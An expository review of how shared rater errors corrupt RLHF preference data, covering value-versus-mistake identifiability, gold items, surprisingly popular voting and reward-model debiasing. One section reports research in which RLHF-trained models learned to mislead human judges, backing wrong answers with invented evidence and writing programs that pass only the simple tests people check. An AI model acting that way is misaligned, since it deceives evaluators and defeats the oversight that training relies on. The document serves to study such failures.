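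Yang and colleagues built their system, also called JABER, on this model. They set its parameters using 16 factual claims whose answers they knew, then tested it on 40 others. The reviewers were all language models, and the researchers gave them background accounts that were sometimes misleading. The system and three similar methods made no errors, and a version that ignored shared bias made one, so the test shows a difference in cost more clearly than a difference in accuracy. In the researchers' example, both a reviewer and a fresh labeller accepted a false publication date for *The Hobbit* from the background account. The system corrected the label only after consulting a third model that had not seen the account and looked up the evidence itself.

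The same paper illustrates the problem more directly. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons with known human preferences, later judgements by language models supported a correct first choice 68.8% of the time and an incorrect one 68.5% of the time. A supporting judgement would therefore move someone who was 50% sure that the first choice was correct to about 50.1%.

### Evidence that human raters make the same mistakes

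Researchers have found shared errors among people too, but each time they needed something other than the raters' labels to find them. Wu and Aji had themselves specified the errors in the answers, so they could tell that crowd workers overrated long answers with major errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* relied on its researchers' careful checks of 300 responses per type of error.

The crowd workers in that study passed the ordinary tests of quality. The researchers sometimes included a response to a different question as an attention check, and workers scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time. Workers also agreed with each other reasonably well about factual errors, with an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In a second, similar experiment, the researchers varied how assertive the responses were by changing the instructions to the models. Crowd workers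 reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

The workers may have trusted a confident tone, or they may have let an overall impression influence their other judgments. In the attention check, they reported more factual errors in responses that answered the wrong question, although the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy on its own. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were looking for.

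Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model changes the errors people make when judging its outputs. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People with relevant experience had 3 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

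The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs and how often their judgements were wrong overall. In one version of the question-answering task, the reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and in the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Task | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after training | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
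|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | up 18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved of the models' outputs more often, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The question-answering models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

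With the task-specific reward model, 58.5% of people's judgements about a choice between two answers were wrong, which is worse than chance. If several such people labelled each question, a model that assumes the raters as a group beat chance would tend to take their mistaken answers as the consensus and treat those who saw through the argument as unreliable.

On the programming task, the raters' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the results of a full set of tests, which served as the correct answer. If their errors had been independent given the correct answer, the correlation between two raters would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so their errors had much in common. A developer who didn't have the tests and assumed independent errors would take the square root of 0.63 and conclude that each rater's judgements had a correlation of about 0.79 with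 the truth.

One reason for this common error is that people checked programs in similar ways, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and rarely trying large or complicated inputs. To imitate this habit, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed others. Errors that only one person makes have little effect on a reward that reflects many people's judgements, so training is most likely to exploit the errors people share.

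The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models had about 7 billion parameters, the time limits were short, and in the programming task the reward came from the researchers' simulation of human checking. In the question-answering task, groups of three to five readers without a time limit decided which answers were correct, so checking against their answers can reveal mistakes that people make in a hurry, but not mistakes that careful readers share.

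### Whether working conditions could shift a whole pool

A shared error may come from the raters' own state rather than from the responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful or distressing work could change what raters prefer, for example by making them favour replies that offer immediate and strong emotional validation. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no evidence that the effect has influenced any model.

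Suppose a rested rater values a measured reply 0.8 more than a soothing one and chooses it 69% of the time, while the same person under strain values it 0.4 less and chooses it 40% of the time. If half of all labels come from people under strain, the measured reply wins about 55% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry rule converts this into a reward advantage of 0.18, and more labels from the same conditions would not bring it closer to the rested rater's 0.8.

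This happens even if each rater's state is independent of everyone else's, because the strain pushes choices in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this from correlation between raters, which reduces the amount of independent information in the labels. If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of 9 independent raters. Correlated errors that favour soothing replies one week and measured replies the next would cancel over many weeks, but a constant push would not.

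Strain might show in the labels, unlike a liking for length that all raters share, because the same person can be rested one day and exhausted another. A developer who recorded working hours, breaks and earlier tasks could check whether choices changed with them, but would see no such change if every rater worked under the same pressure all the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets rarely include these records, and that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with much less about people who compare AI responses.

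## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes

Even a complete record of a person's choices is consistent with many combinations of values and mistakes. Studying one rater closely is therefore not enough to identify errors that a whole pool shares, even though someone who misjudges one pair may act on the same wish correctly elsewhere.

### A complete record of one person

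In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The easy goal inference problem is to work out from this table any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open, even though it leaves out the usual difficulties, such as having few labels per rater.

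Choosing the model that best predicts the person doesn't solve the problem. The table already predicts perfectly, and an AI that followed it would repeat the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to drop, and only the error model specifies that. Suppose a rater always picks the answer that says leftovers keep for ten days. If one error model treats this as a false belief, the AI should give the correct figure. If another treats it as a preference, the AI should keep saying ten days. Both models predict the labels equally well.

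*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to predict people's behaviour from attributing them to help people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the first purpose, in which we attribute beliefs and desires to others to predict what they will do. Someone who wants to help a person needs to know which preferences to satisfy, and an attribution that predicts well may be useless for this.

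### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem into a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. If π is the person's complete behaviour, then

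p(R) = π

The developer knows π and has to find p and R.

Consider a smoker who faces only two situations. When there is a cigarette on the table, they smoke it. When a friend asks about next month, they say they want to stop. The hyperbolic discounting described earlier explains both. Suppose the smoker values the pleasure of a cigarette at 1 and the health benefit of not smoking it, which arrives 30 days later, at 10, and divides each value by 1 plus the delay in days. Today the pleasure counts as 1 and the health benefit as 10 / 31 = 0.32, so they smoke. For a cigarette 30 days from now, the pleasure counts as 1 / 31 = 0.03 and the health benefit as 10 / 61 = 0.16, so they would rather not smoke it, and they tell the friend so.

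That is the common-sense explanation, but others fit the same two facts exactly.

| Explanation | What the smoker wants | How the smoker acts on it | What an assistant serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Health (10) more than cigarettes (1) | Gives too little weight to the future | Help the smoker stop |
| Rational smoker | Cigarettes, and the friend's approval | Chooses the best option | Help the smoker smoke and keep the friend happy |
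| Habit | Nothing | Does the same things whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |
| Self-approval | To do exactly what they already do (reward 1, and 0 for anything else) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Help them carry on as they are |
| Contrariness | To avoid exactly what they already do (reward −1, and 0 for anything else) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop them smoking, and stop them saying they want to quit |
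| Reversed temptation | To avoid health (−10) more than cigarettes (−1) | Gives too little weight to the future and chooses the worst option | Keep them smoking |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the habit, self-approval and contrariness explanations degenerate, because each can be built mechanically from any behaviour. The reversed explanation instead starts from the common-sense one and changes the sign of both parts. Today its smoker compares −1 for the cigarette with −0.32 for not smoking, and picks the cigarette because its number is lower. For next month they compare −0.03 for smoking with −0.16 for not smoking, and pick not smoking for the same reason. The two sign changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same as under the common-sense explanation.

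The theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever reward function it receives. This is the habit explanation again, except that the smoker's reward function can be anything. Observing the smoker for longer would not rule out any reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the developer knows everything the smoker would ever do.

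Excluding planners that ignore their reward, on the grounds that they aren't planning in any ordinary sense, would still allow the reversed smoker, whose choices depend on their reward but in the wrong direction. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any planner capable of producing the behaviour, there is a reward function that makes it do so. The choice of error model therefore largely determines which values the developer infers, as the rater's assumed confidence did in the false-claim example.

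Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. Suppose that stopping is worth 1 to the smoker and smoking −1, or the other way round, and the assistant doesn't know which. Helping with the wrong one leaves the smoker 2 worse off than helping with the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in both cases, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

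### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

The usual response to many theories that fit the data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the behaviour. A program for any pair that fits is therefore also, with a short addition, a program for the behaviour.
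2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines produce each degenerate pair. For the habit explanation, the planner is the behaviour itself and the reward is zero everywhere.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than any other pair that fits, including the true one:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(true pair) + c

Here c is the length of the short additions. A program for the reversed pair only needs to change two signs, so its length is also within c of the true pair's length.

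The inequality shows only that the true pair can't be much shorter than the degenerate ones. Simplicity would mislead the developer only if the true pair were longer than them or about the same length. The standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so if c were 10 bits, the true pair could still be about 1,000 times as probable as a degenerate one. The reversed pair is harder to rule out, because a planner that picks the lowest value takes no more code than one that picks the highest. Simplicity therefore gives the developer almost no reason to choose between the smoker who wants health and the one who wants to avoid health.

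The program's length also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that short programs can do a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. They rely on intuition to judge how short these programs must be, and they call the resulting claims semi-formal. This seems a minor weakness, because a developer would have to know the true pair already to design a language that favours it.

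A more serious gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. A reasonable account of a person has to state how large each bias is in each situation. For example, thinking of irrelevant digits from their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information, because in them the person either never makes a mistake or makes one every time.

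Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the information needed to tell values from mistakes isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same acts. When Slovic and Tversky studied a famous puzzle about choosing between gambles in 1974, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's biases thus depends partly on who is giving it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

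The true pair could still be the shortest program for the behaviour, even if it is complicated. If the smoker's brain stored wants separately from a faulty procedure for acting on them, the shortest way to reproduce the behaviour might be to simulate both. The habit explanation would then have to contain the same simulation plus a wrapper, so it would be slightly longer. Physicists have also searched for centuries and found complicated laws, but that is no reason to expect the simplest theory of physics to be a bare list of events.

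Whether the conjecture holds may therefore depend on how the brain works. Christiano doubts that people are rational agents with noise added. He describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and suspects that a principled answer to what the brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's values. If he is right, the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour has no part that corresponds to wants, and separating wants from mistakes takes extra information. This makes the conjecture plausible, but it is still unproved.

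NeurIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published the reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer objected that the draft simply assumed the key claim about complexity, and that the constant could be so large that the result meant little. This reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' reply. Another complained that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on people.

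Other measures of simplicity help little. Penalising programs that run slowly does not rule out the habit explanation, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but not a mixture of them, such as one in which a smoker acts from habit on weekdays and from self-approval at weekends. The proof is specific to program length, however. In a note on Armstrong's shorter account of the argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah writes that it doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the penalties that machine learning uses to keep models simple, though he regards it as suggestive.

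### Whether the strange explanations arise in practice

Developers do not fit rater models by searching through all possible programs. The Bradley-Terry rule with a positive β is a planner that picks the better response more often than not, so choosing it rules out the habit explanation and the reversed one before the developer has seen any labels. Such models can still be useful, but the theorem shows that the developer's assumption, not the labels, rules out those explanations.

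Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, because the consequences of these tasks extend beyond any simple domain. Some rating tasks, such as choosing the answer with the correct sum, are like driving. Others ask about matters on which raters are reliably misled, and for these a simple model fits the labels well but infers the wrong values.

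With a correct model of a person's errors, an observer can even learn from their mistakes. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person can head for one of two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice gives no information about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the person is an optimist can infer which reward they prefer.

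Developers who don't know which biases a person has might try to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They simulated six kinds of person, each with and without random noise: optimal, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident that their moves would succeed, and underconfident that they would.

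The researchers represented the planner by a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs moves. They could train the network to match the person's moves when the rewards were known, and then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its moves matched those in new grids. Because of the theorem, they needed assumptions. All their methods assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, which is already a strong claim about people. They then added one of two further assumptions:

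- The developer knows what the person wanted in some tasks. The researchers used 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations in this way and inferred rewards for the other 1,000.
- The person is close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

To score a method, they let an optimal planner act on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner earned. They also measured how often the method predicted the person's moves after the walls of the grid changed. The table averages the results over the six kinds of person.

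| How the method modelled the planner | Reward earned, people without noise | Reward earned, noisy people | Moves predicted, people without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that copies an optimal planner | 87% | 47% | 60% |
| Network that copies a noisy, roughly optimal planner | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Network that starts as optimal, then adjusts with the rewards | 87% | 86% | 62% |
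| Network that adjusts with the rewards, without the optimal start | 3% | 3% | 70% |
| Exact optimal planner, no network | 96% | 48% | 25% |

The method without an optimal start predicted moves best but earned almost nothing, while the exact planner predicted them worst but, for people without noise, earned the most. Ties probably explain part of the difference in prediction, because several moves are often equally good, and a learned planner can pick up which of them a person tends to make, while an exact planner can't. Even so, a developer who chose among the six methods by prediction accuracy would have picked the least useful one, which is the kind of failure that Christiano's argument allows for.

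The method without an optimal start also earned 2.6% for each of the 12 kinds of person, noisy or not. This suggests that its inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour it had seen, as one would expect if the network had learned to predict the moves without using those rewards. If so, a form of the habit explanation can arise in ordinary training, without a search over programs.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the biases helps, but that the inaccuracy of the network planner far outweighs the benefit. They compared the planners on an optimal person without noise, for whom the exact planner earned 98% and the learned ones about 87%. For noisy people, the exact planner earned 48% and the learned ones 86% to 92%, so an exact planner is better only when its assumption about the person is nearly right. All the people were simulated, and the 7,000 tasks with known rewards are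 far more than a developer could expect to have for a real rater.

### What people assume about one another

We constantly judge what other people want, despite the theorem. Most people would say that the smoker wants to stop and keeps giving in, and few would suggest that the smoker hates health and plans backwards. In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, people who read about the walk to lunch also gave broadly similar explanations of it.

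Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so if people agree about each other's wants, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions. A normative assumption states which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and it distinguishes between pairs that predict exactly the same acts. Examples are "people usually want to be healthy" and "people give too much weight to the present".

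The agreement has limits, as the American and Indian explanations of the same acts show. It also isn't evidence that the shared assumptions are true. People could agree because they share a mistaken view of human nature, and their labels or judgements would look the same either way, as in the two worlds of the previous section. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a developer infer the rest from enough data, but they don't claim to have found such a set.

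We also need assumptions to judge whether an outside influence has changed a person's values or overridden them. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an observer presses a switch, and from then on presses another. Even when its whole program is visible, three accounts fit its behaviour. The switch may have overridden its wish for the first button, freed it to follow a lasting wish for the second, or changed which button it enjoys. The same question arises when a smoker takes a drug and loses the craving, or when a user's tastes shift after months with a persuasive assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products.

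### Using a person's own account of their mistakes

The smoker's statement that they want to stop doesn't settle which explanation is right. The table in the easy goal inference problem already includes everything the person would say, so the statement is one more act that every explanation has to account for. On one explanation, a rational smoker says it to please the friend, and on the other, a habitual smoker says it out of habit.

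Statements become evidence about values once the developer assumes that they are sincere. Suppose the developer assumes that anyone who says they want to stop smoking has a reward function that ranks not smoking above smoking. This excludes four of the six explanations in the table, leaving temptation and contrariness. Contrariness remains because the contrary smoker also ranks not smoking above smoking, but wants to keep quiet about it, and fails both to stop and to keep quiet. To exclude contrariness, the developer needs a further assumption, such as that people usually manage to say what they mean to say.

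Sincerity also varies with the situation. Suppose that half of all smokers really want to stop and that 95% of them say so when asked. If 40% of the others tell a doctor the same thing to avoid a lecture, a smoker who says it to a doctor means it with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) = 0.70

If only 10% of the others say it in an anonymous survey, the probability is 0.90. These probabilities depend on the 40% and the 10%, which the developer can't measure without knowing which smokers mean what they say. The developer therefore needs a separate error model for statements.

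People's accounts of their own errors are not very stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that question order changed how people described their values and that people tend not to see their own biases. They therefore reject simply adopting a person's assessment of their own rationality, which could change with how the question is asked.

The same caution applies to asking raters whether they stand by their labels, as Chew and colleagues did. When a rater rejects an earlier label, the developer counts the later judgement as what the rater really thinks. That is usually sensible if the rater had more time and saw an explanation. But if the rater was careful the first time and tired at the review, the developer would count a correct label as the error. Controlling the conditions of the review can make the assumption more plausible, but the developer can't tell from the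 two answers alone which was the mistake.

Evidence from inside a person's head might separate their values from their mistakes better than anything they do or say. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob, who has been playing confidently. She can call or fold, and she calls. She may want money and think that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he will probably win. Both reward functions explain the call, although they are exact opposites in this hand.

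Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell the difference. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and a brain has no labels. A neuroscientist who found the relevant activity would still have to decide what it stood for, which Armstrong and Mindermann regard as the old problem of how symbols get their meaning. Watching Alice play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards, would usually persuade an ordinary observer, but only because that observer already assumes a great deal about what people want.

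## Using outside information to find and correct shared errors

Labels alone are not enough to detect an error that the whole pool of raters shares. Evidence of such an error can come from correct answers, experiments on the responses, raters who know more or make different errors, or an extra question to the same raters. Each source depends on its own assumption and fails when that assumption is false.

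### Gold items

A gold item is a pair of responses for which the developer knows the better one from a source other than the raters, such as an expert's judgement or a later event. The developer mixes gold items with ordinary pairs, so that raters take the same care over both, and counts how often the raters' consensus on the gold items is wrong.

In the misled world described earlier, the consensus answer is wrong on 20% of pairs. Suppose the developer picks 100 pairs at random, obtains the correct answer to each, and has enough people judge them to make the consensus clear. About 20 of the consensus answers should be wrong, and the standard error of the estimated rate is

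√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

The 95% range for the error rate is therefore about 12% to 28%. This rules out the accurate world, where the consensus answer is always true, but is still wide. When A, B and C agreed, the rater model gave their answer a 97% probability of being true. If the error rate is 12%, that answer is true 86% of the time, and if it is 28%, 71% of the time. Halving the width of the range would take 400 gold items.

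An overall error rate doesn't show which labels to change. Suppose that, out of 100 gold items, the consensus favours the longer response on 60 and is wrong on 18 of those, and favours the shorter response on 40 and is wrong on 2 of those. Its error rate is then 30% when it favours the longer response and 5% when it favours the shorter one. The developer should give less weight to labels that favour the longer response but has no reason to reverse them, because most are still correct. To justify reversing labels, the developer would have to find a narrower group in which the consensus is usually wrong, such as long answers about food safety, and 100 gold items might include only a few of those.

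Gold items can also show whether a correction helps. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) tested a correction that gives less weight to people who label many items. In simulations, it helped when the busiest workers were the least accurate and did harm otherwise. On real questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with two labels each, it raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 77% to 81%. On sentiment judgements, where busy workers were slightly more accurate, it made almost no difference. They note that a developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because that requires the correct answers.

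The estimate also depends on the gold items resembling the rest of the data. Developers will tend to have more gold items for facts and sums than for advice or tone, because facts and sums are easier to check. Raters' error rate on questions about storage times is a poor guide to their error rate on replies to a grieving user.

A more serious problem arises when the experts who supply the gold answers share the raters' bias. Suppose length misleads the experts on half of the pairs where it misleads the raters. On those pairs the wrong consensus matches the wrong gold answer, so the developer finds an error rate of 10% instead of 20%. If length misleads the experts on all of those pairs, the developer finds no errors, and more gold items would only make the false result look more certain. Experts' independent mistakes raise the measured rate instead. If they are wrong at random on 5% of items,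 it rises from 20% to 23%.

Real experts can share the crowd's errors. Wu and Aji's experts preferred long answers with a minor error as often as the crowd workers did, so gold answers from them would mostly confirm the crowd's choice in those cases, whether or not it was a mistake. But they would expose the crowd's preference for long answers with major errors.

Later outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true or a program passed its tests, avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. But most responses have no such outcome, and an outcome measures only one quality. Tests can show that a program works, for example, but not that a colleague could understand it. Where raters differ only in taste, there is no correct answer to use for a gold item.

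### Changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed

Developers can find a bias by experiment without knowing which response is better. They make two versions of a response that differ in one feature and check whether raters prefer one. Randomising the order of the responses, as described earlier, is the simplest example.

To test for length bias, the developer could ask raters to compare the answer "three to four days" with a padded version that gives the same figure. If 60% choose the padded version, the Bradley-Terry rule gives the padding a reward advantage of about 0.41. This is the length bonus shared by all raters, which a rater model can't estimate.

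Treating the 0.41 as bias assumes that the padding has no value to the reader. In the leftovers example, an experiment that added detail without changing accuracy would measure 1.6, the sum of the shared bias (1.2) and the rater's taste for detail (0.4). It could not show how much of the 1.6 was a mistake.

Changing only one feature of a text is also hard, because rewriting changes the wording in other ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore used a language model to rewrite each response with more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature, and paired the two rewrites. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. For each pair, the researchers compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people.

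The reward models preferred the longer version 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often, so this counted as good agreement. If people overrate lists, this test would miss the bias because it treats their majority vote as correct.

The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, which could explain why the models favour lists and jargon. But judging by the study's counts, raters chose the longer response only about 46% of the time and the vague one about 4% of the time, so these labels don't explain why the models favour length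 and vagueness. Those preferences may come from other features that often occur with length and vagueness, or from the language models on which the reward models were built.

### Raters who know more or err differently

A developer can also ask people with more time, better sources or more expertise to judge some pairs again, and compare their answers with the original raters' consensus. This assumes that what misled the original raters does not also mislead the new ones.

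The model from Yang and colleagues shows how much it matters whether the bias also affects the arbitrator. In the earlier example, repeated reviews left the developer 84% sure that a label was correct, with a 16% chance that a shared bias was hiding an error. Suppose the developer asks an arbitrator who is right 95% of the time without the bias, which corresponds to a strength of judgement w = 3. If the label is incorrect and the bias pushes the arbitrator towards it by d, the arbitrator finds the correct answer with probability σ(3 − d).

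| Push of the bias on the arbitrator | Arbitrator is right when the label is wrong | Arbitrator is right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 27% | 84% |

In the last row, the arbitrator is much better informed than the reviewers but barely improves the developer's existing 84% chance of being right. Yang and colleagues' system therefore compares the arbitrator's fee with the expected saving from fewer errors. In the first row, arbitration cuts the risk of error from 16% to 5%, so it is worthwhile if the fee is less than about 11% of the cost of an error. But the developer needs to know the push to do this calculation, and estimating it requires cases with known answers.

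Another option is to recruit raters whose biases differ, so that they have less in common apart from what they should be judging. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that each rater's reward depends on some of the hidden factors in a response, and prove that the data determine the factors all raters share if the raters' weights on these factors vary enough.

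Suppose rater A responds to accuracy and length, B to accuracy and politeness, and C to accuracy and formatting. Accuracy is the only shared factor, so a reward model that uses only shared factors ignores the other three. But if all three raters respond to length, length is a shared factor too. Ng and colleagues note that a spurious factor that everyone considers is indistinguishable from a true one. The method can also drop accuracy from the reward if C can't judge it, because accuracy is then no longer shared. Ng and colleagues did not test this version of their method. They tested only the case where the developer can measure the unwanted feature.

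### Asking raters to predict other raters' answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs no experts. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) reports, for example, that the majority often wrongly answers yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this also know that many others will get it wrong. Almost everyone therefore predicts a large majority for yes, and "no" gets more votes than predicted.

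The leftovers pair shows why the method can work. Suppose 90% of raters would choose the ten-day response if ten days were correct, but only 65% would choose it if three to four days were correct, because some people would know better. Raters know both percentages but not which applies, and at first they consider the two cases equally likely. A rater who gives a probability of p to ten days being correct predicts that the ten-day response will get

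65% + 25% × p

of the votes. This is at least 65% whatever p is. By Bayes' theorem, p is 0.58 for a rater who chose the ten-day response and 0.22 for one who chose the short response, so they predict 80% and 71%. If three to four days is correct, the average prediction is 76%, but only 65% choose the ten-day response. The short response gets 35% when raters expected 24%, so the method selects it. If ten days were correct, 90% would choose it against an average prediction of 79%, and the method would select the ten-day response.

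The predictions provide information that the labels don't contain, so the argument about two worlds with the same labels doesn't apply to them. The method also assumes that raters know how votes would be divided if a different answer were true. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) calls this knowledge of counterfactual worlds and cites evidence that people treat their own answer as a clue to other people's. If they give that clue too much weight, the method fails. Suppose the 35% who chose the short response expected 70% of raters to agree with them, while the others expected 20% to choose it. The average prediction would be 37.5%, so the short response, at 35%, would be surprisingly unpopular.

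The method also fails if no one has the relevant knowledge. According to PsyPost, Seung said the method doesn't require knowing who has specialised information, only that it exists. If length misled every rater equally, 65% might choose the ten-day response whichever answer was correct. Raters who knew this would predict 65%, so comparing the predicted and actual shares would give no information.

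Prelec and colleagues tested the method on subjects such as state capitals, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. But the method needs many people per question. With five raters in the leftovers example, a majority vote selects the ten-day response 76% of the time, and the surprisingly popular method selects it 43% of the time. It would take about 60 raters to distinguish the 11-point gap between votes and predictions clearly from chance, and MultiPref has four labels per comparison.

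Prelec and colleagues suggest that the method could also be used to judge artistic merit, but using it on matters of taste is risky. If 35% of raters prefer short answers and people expected only 24% to, the method would treat short answers as correct, even though people had only underestimated how common this preference is.

### Removing a named feature from a reward model

Several methods can reduce a known bias in a reward model. Each requires someone to name the feature involved, such as response length, so that the method has examples with and without it or a way to measure it. Someone must also judge that the feature should not affect the reward. Nobody can determine this from the labels, so treating length as irrelevant is a normative assumption, like the belief that a smoker wants to be healthy.

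One approach is to add training examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward model to prefer the original choice. The models then disagreed with the human majority less often, by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already scored lists about as favourably as people did. This was an overcorrection only if people are right to like lists so much.

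Ng and colleagues instead separate the hidden factors that vary with a measured feature from those that do not, and train the reward model on the second group. They tested this by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right" mostly to the preferred responses in the training data and changing how often it appeared with the correct answer in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. The phrase was easy to measure and had no value of its own, but if the feature were length, the method would remove everything that varies with length, possibly including useful detail.

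A third method works on a reward model after training. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, averaged h over responses with a feature and over otherwise similar responses without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p associated with the feature. The researchers then removed the part of h that lies in that direction:

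h′ = h − (p · h) p

They applied this to five reward models. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised correct answers for being long, sometimes so much that they preferred a concise wrong answer. The newer models' developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the length direction reduced both kinds of bias. It also reduced the models' bias against answers that began by admitting uncertainty and, in three of the five models, their bias towards answers in particular positions. Average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction.

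The method failed for sycophancy. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model had answered correctly, the models preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, because the models represented agreement with right and wrong users in much the same way. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards varied with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. They expect that removing a single direction would not fix this, because the style signal is mixed up with the content.

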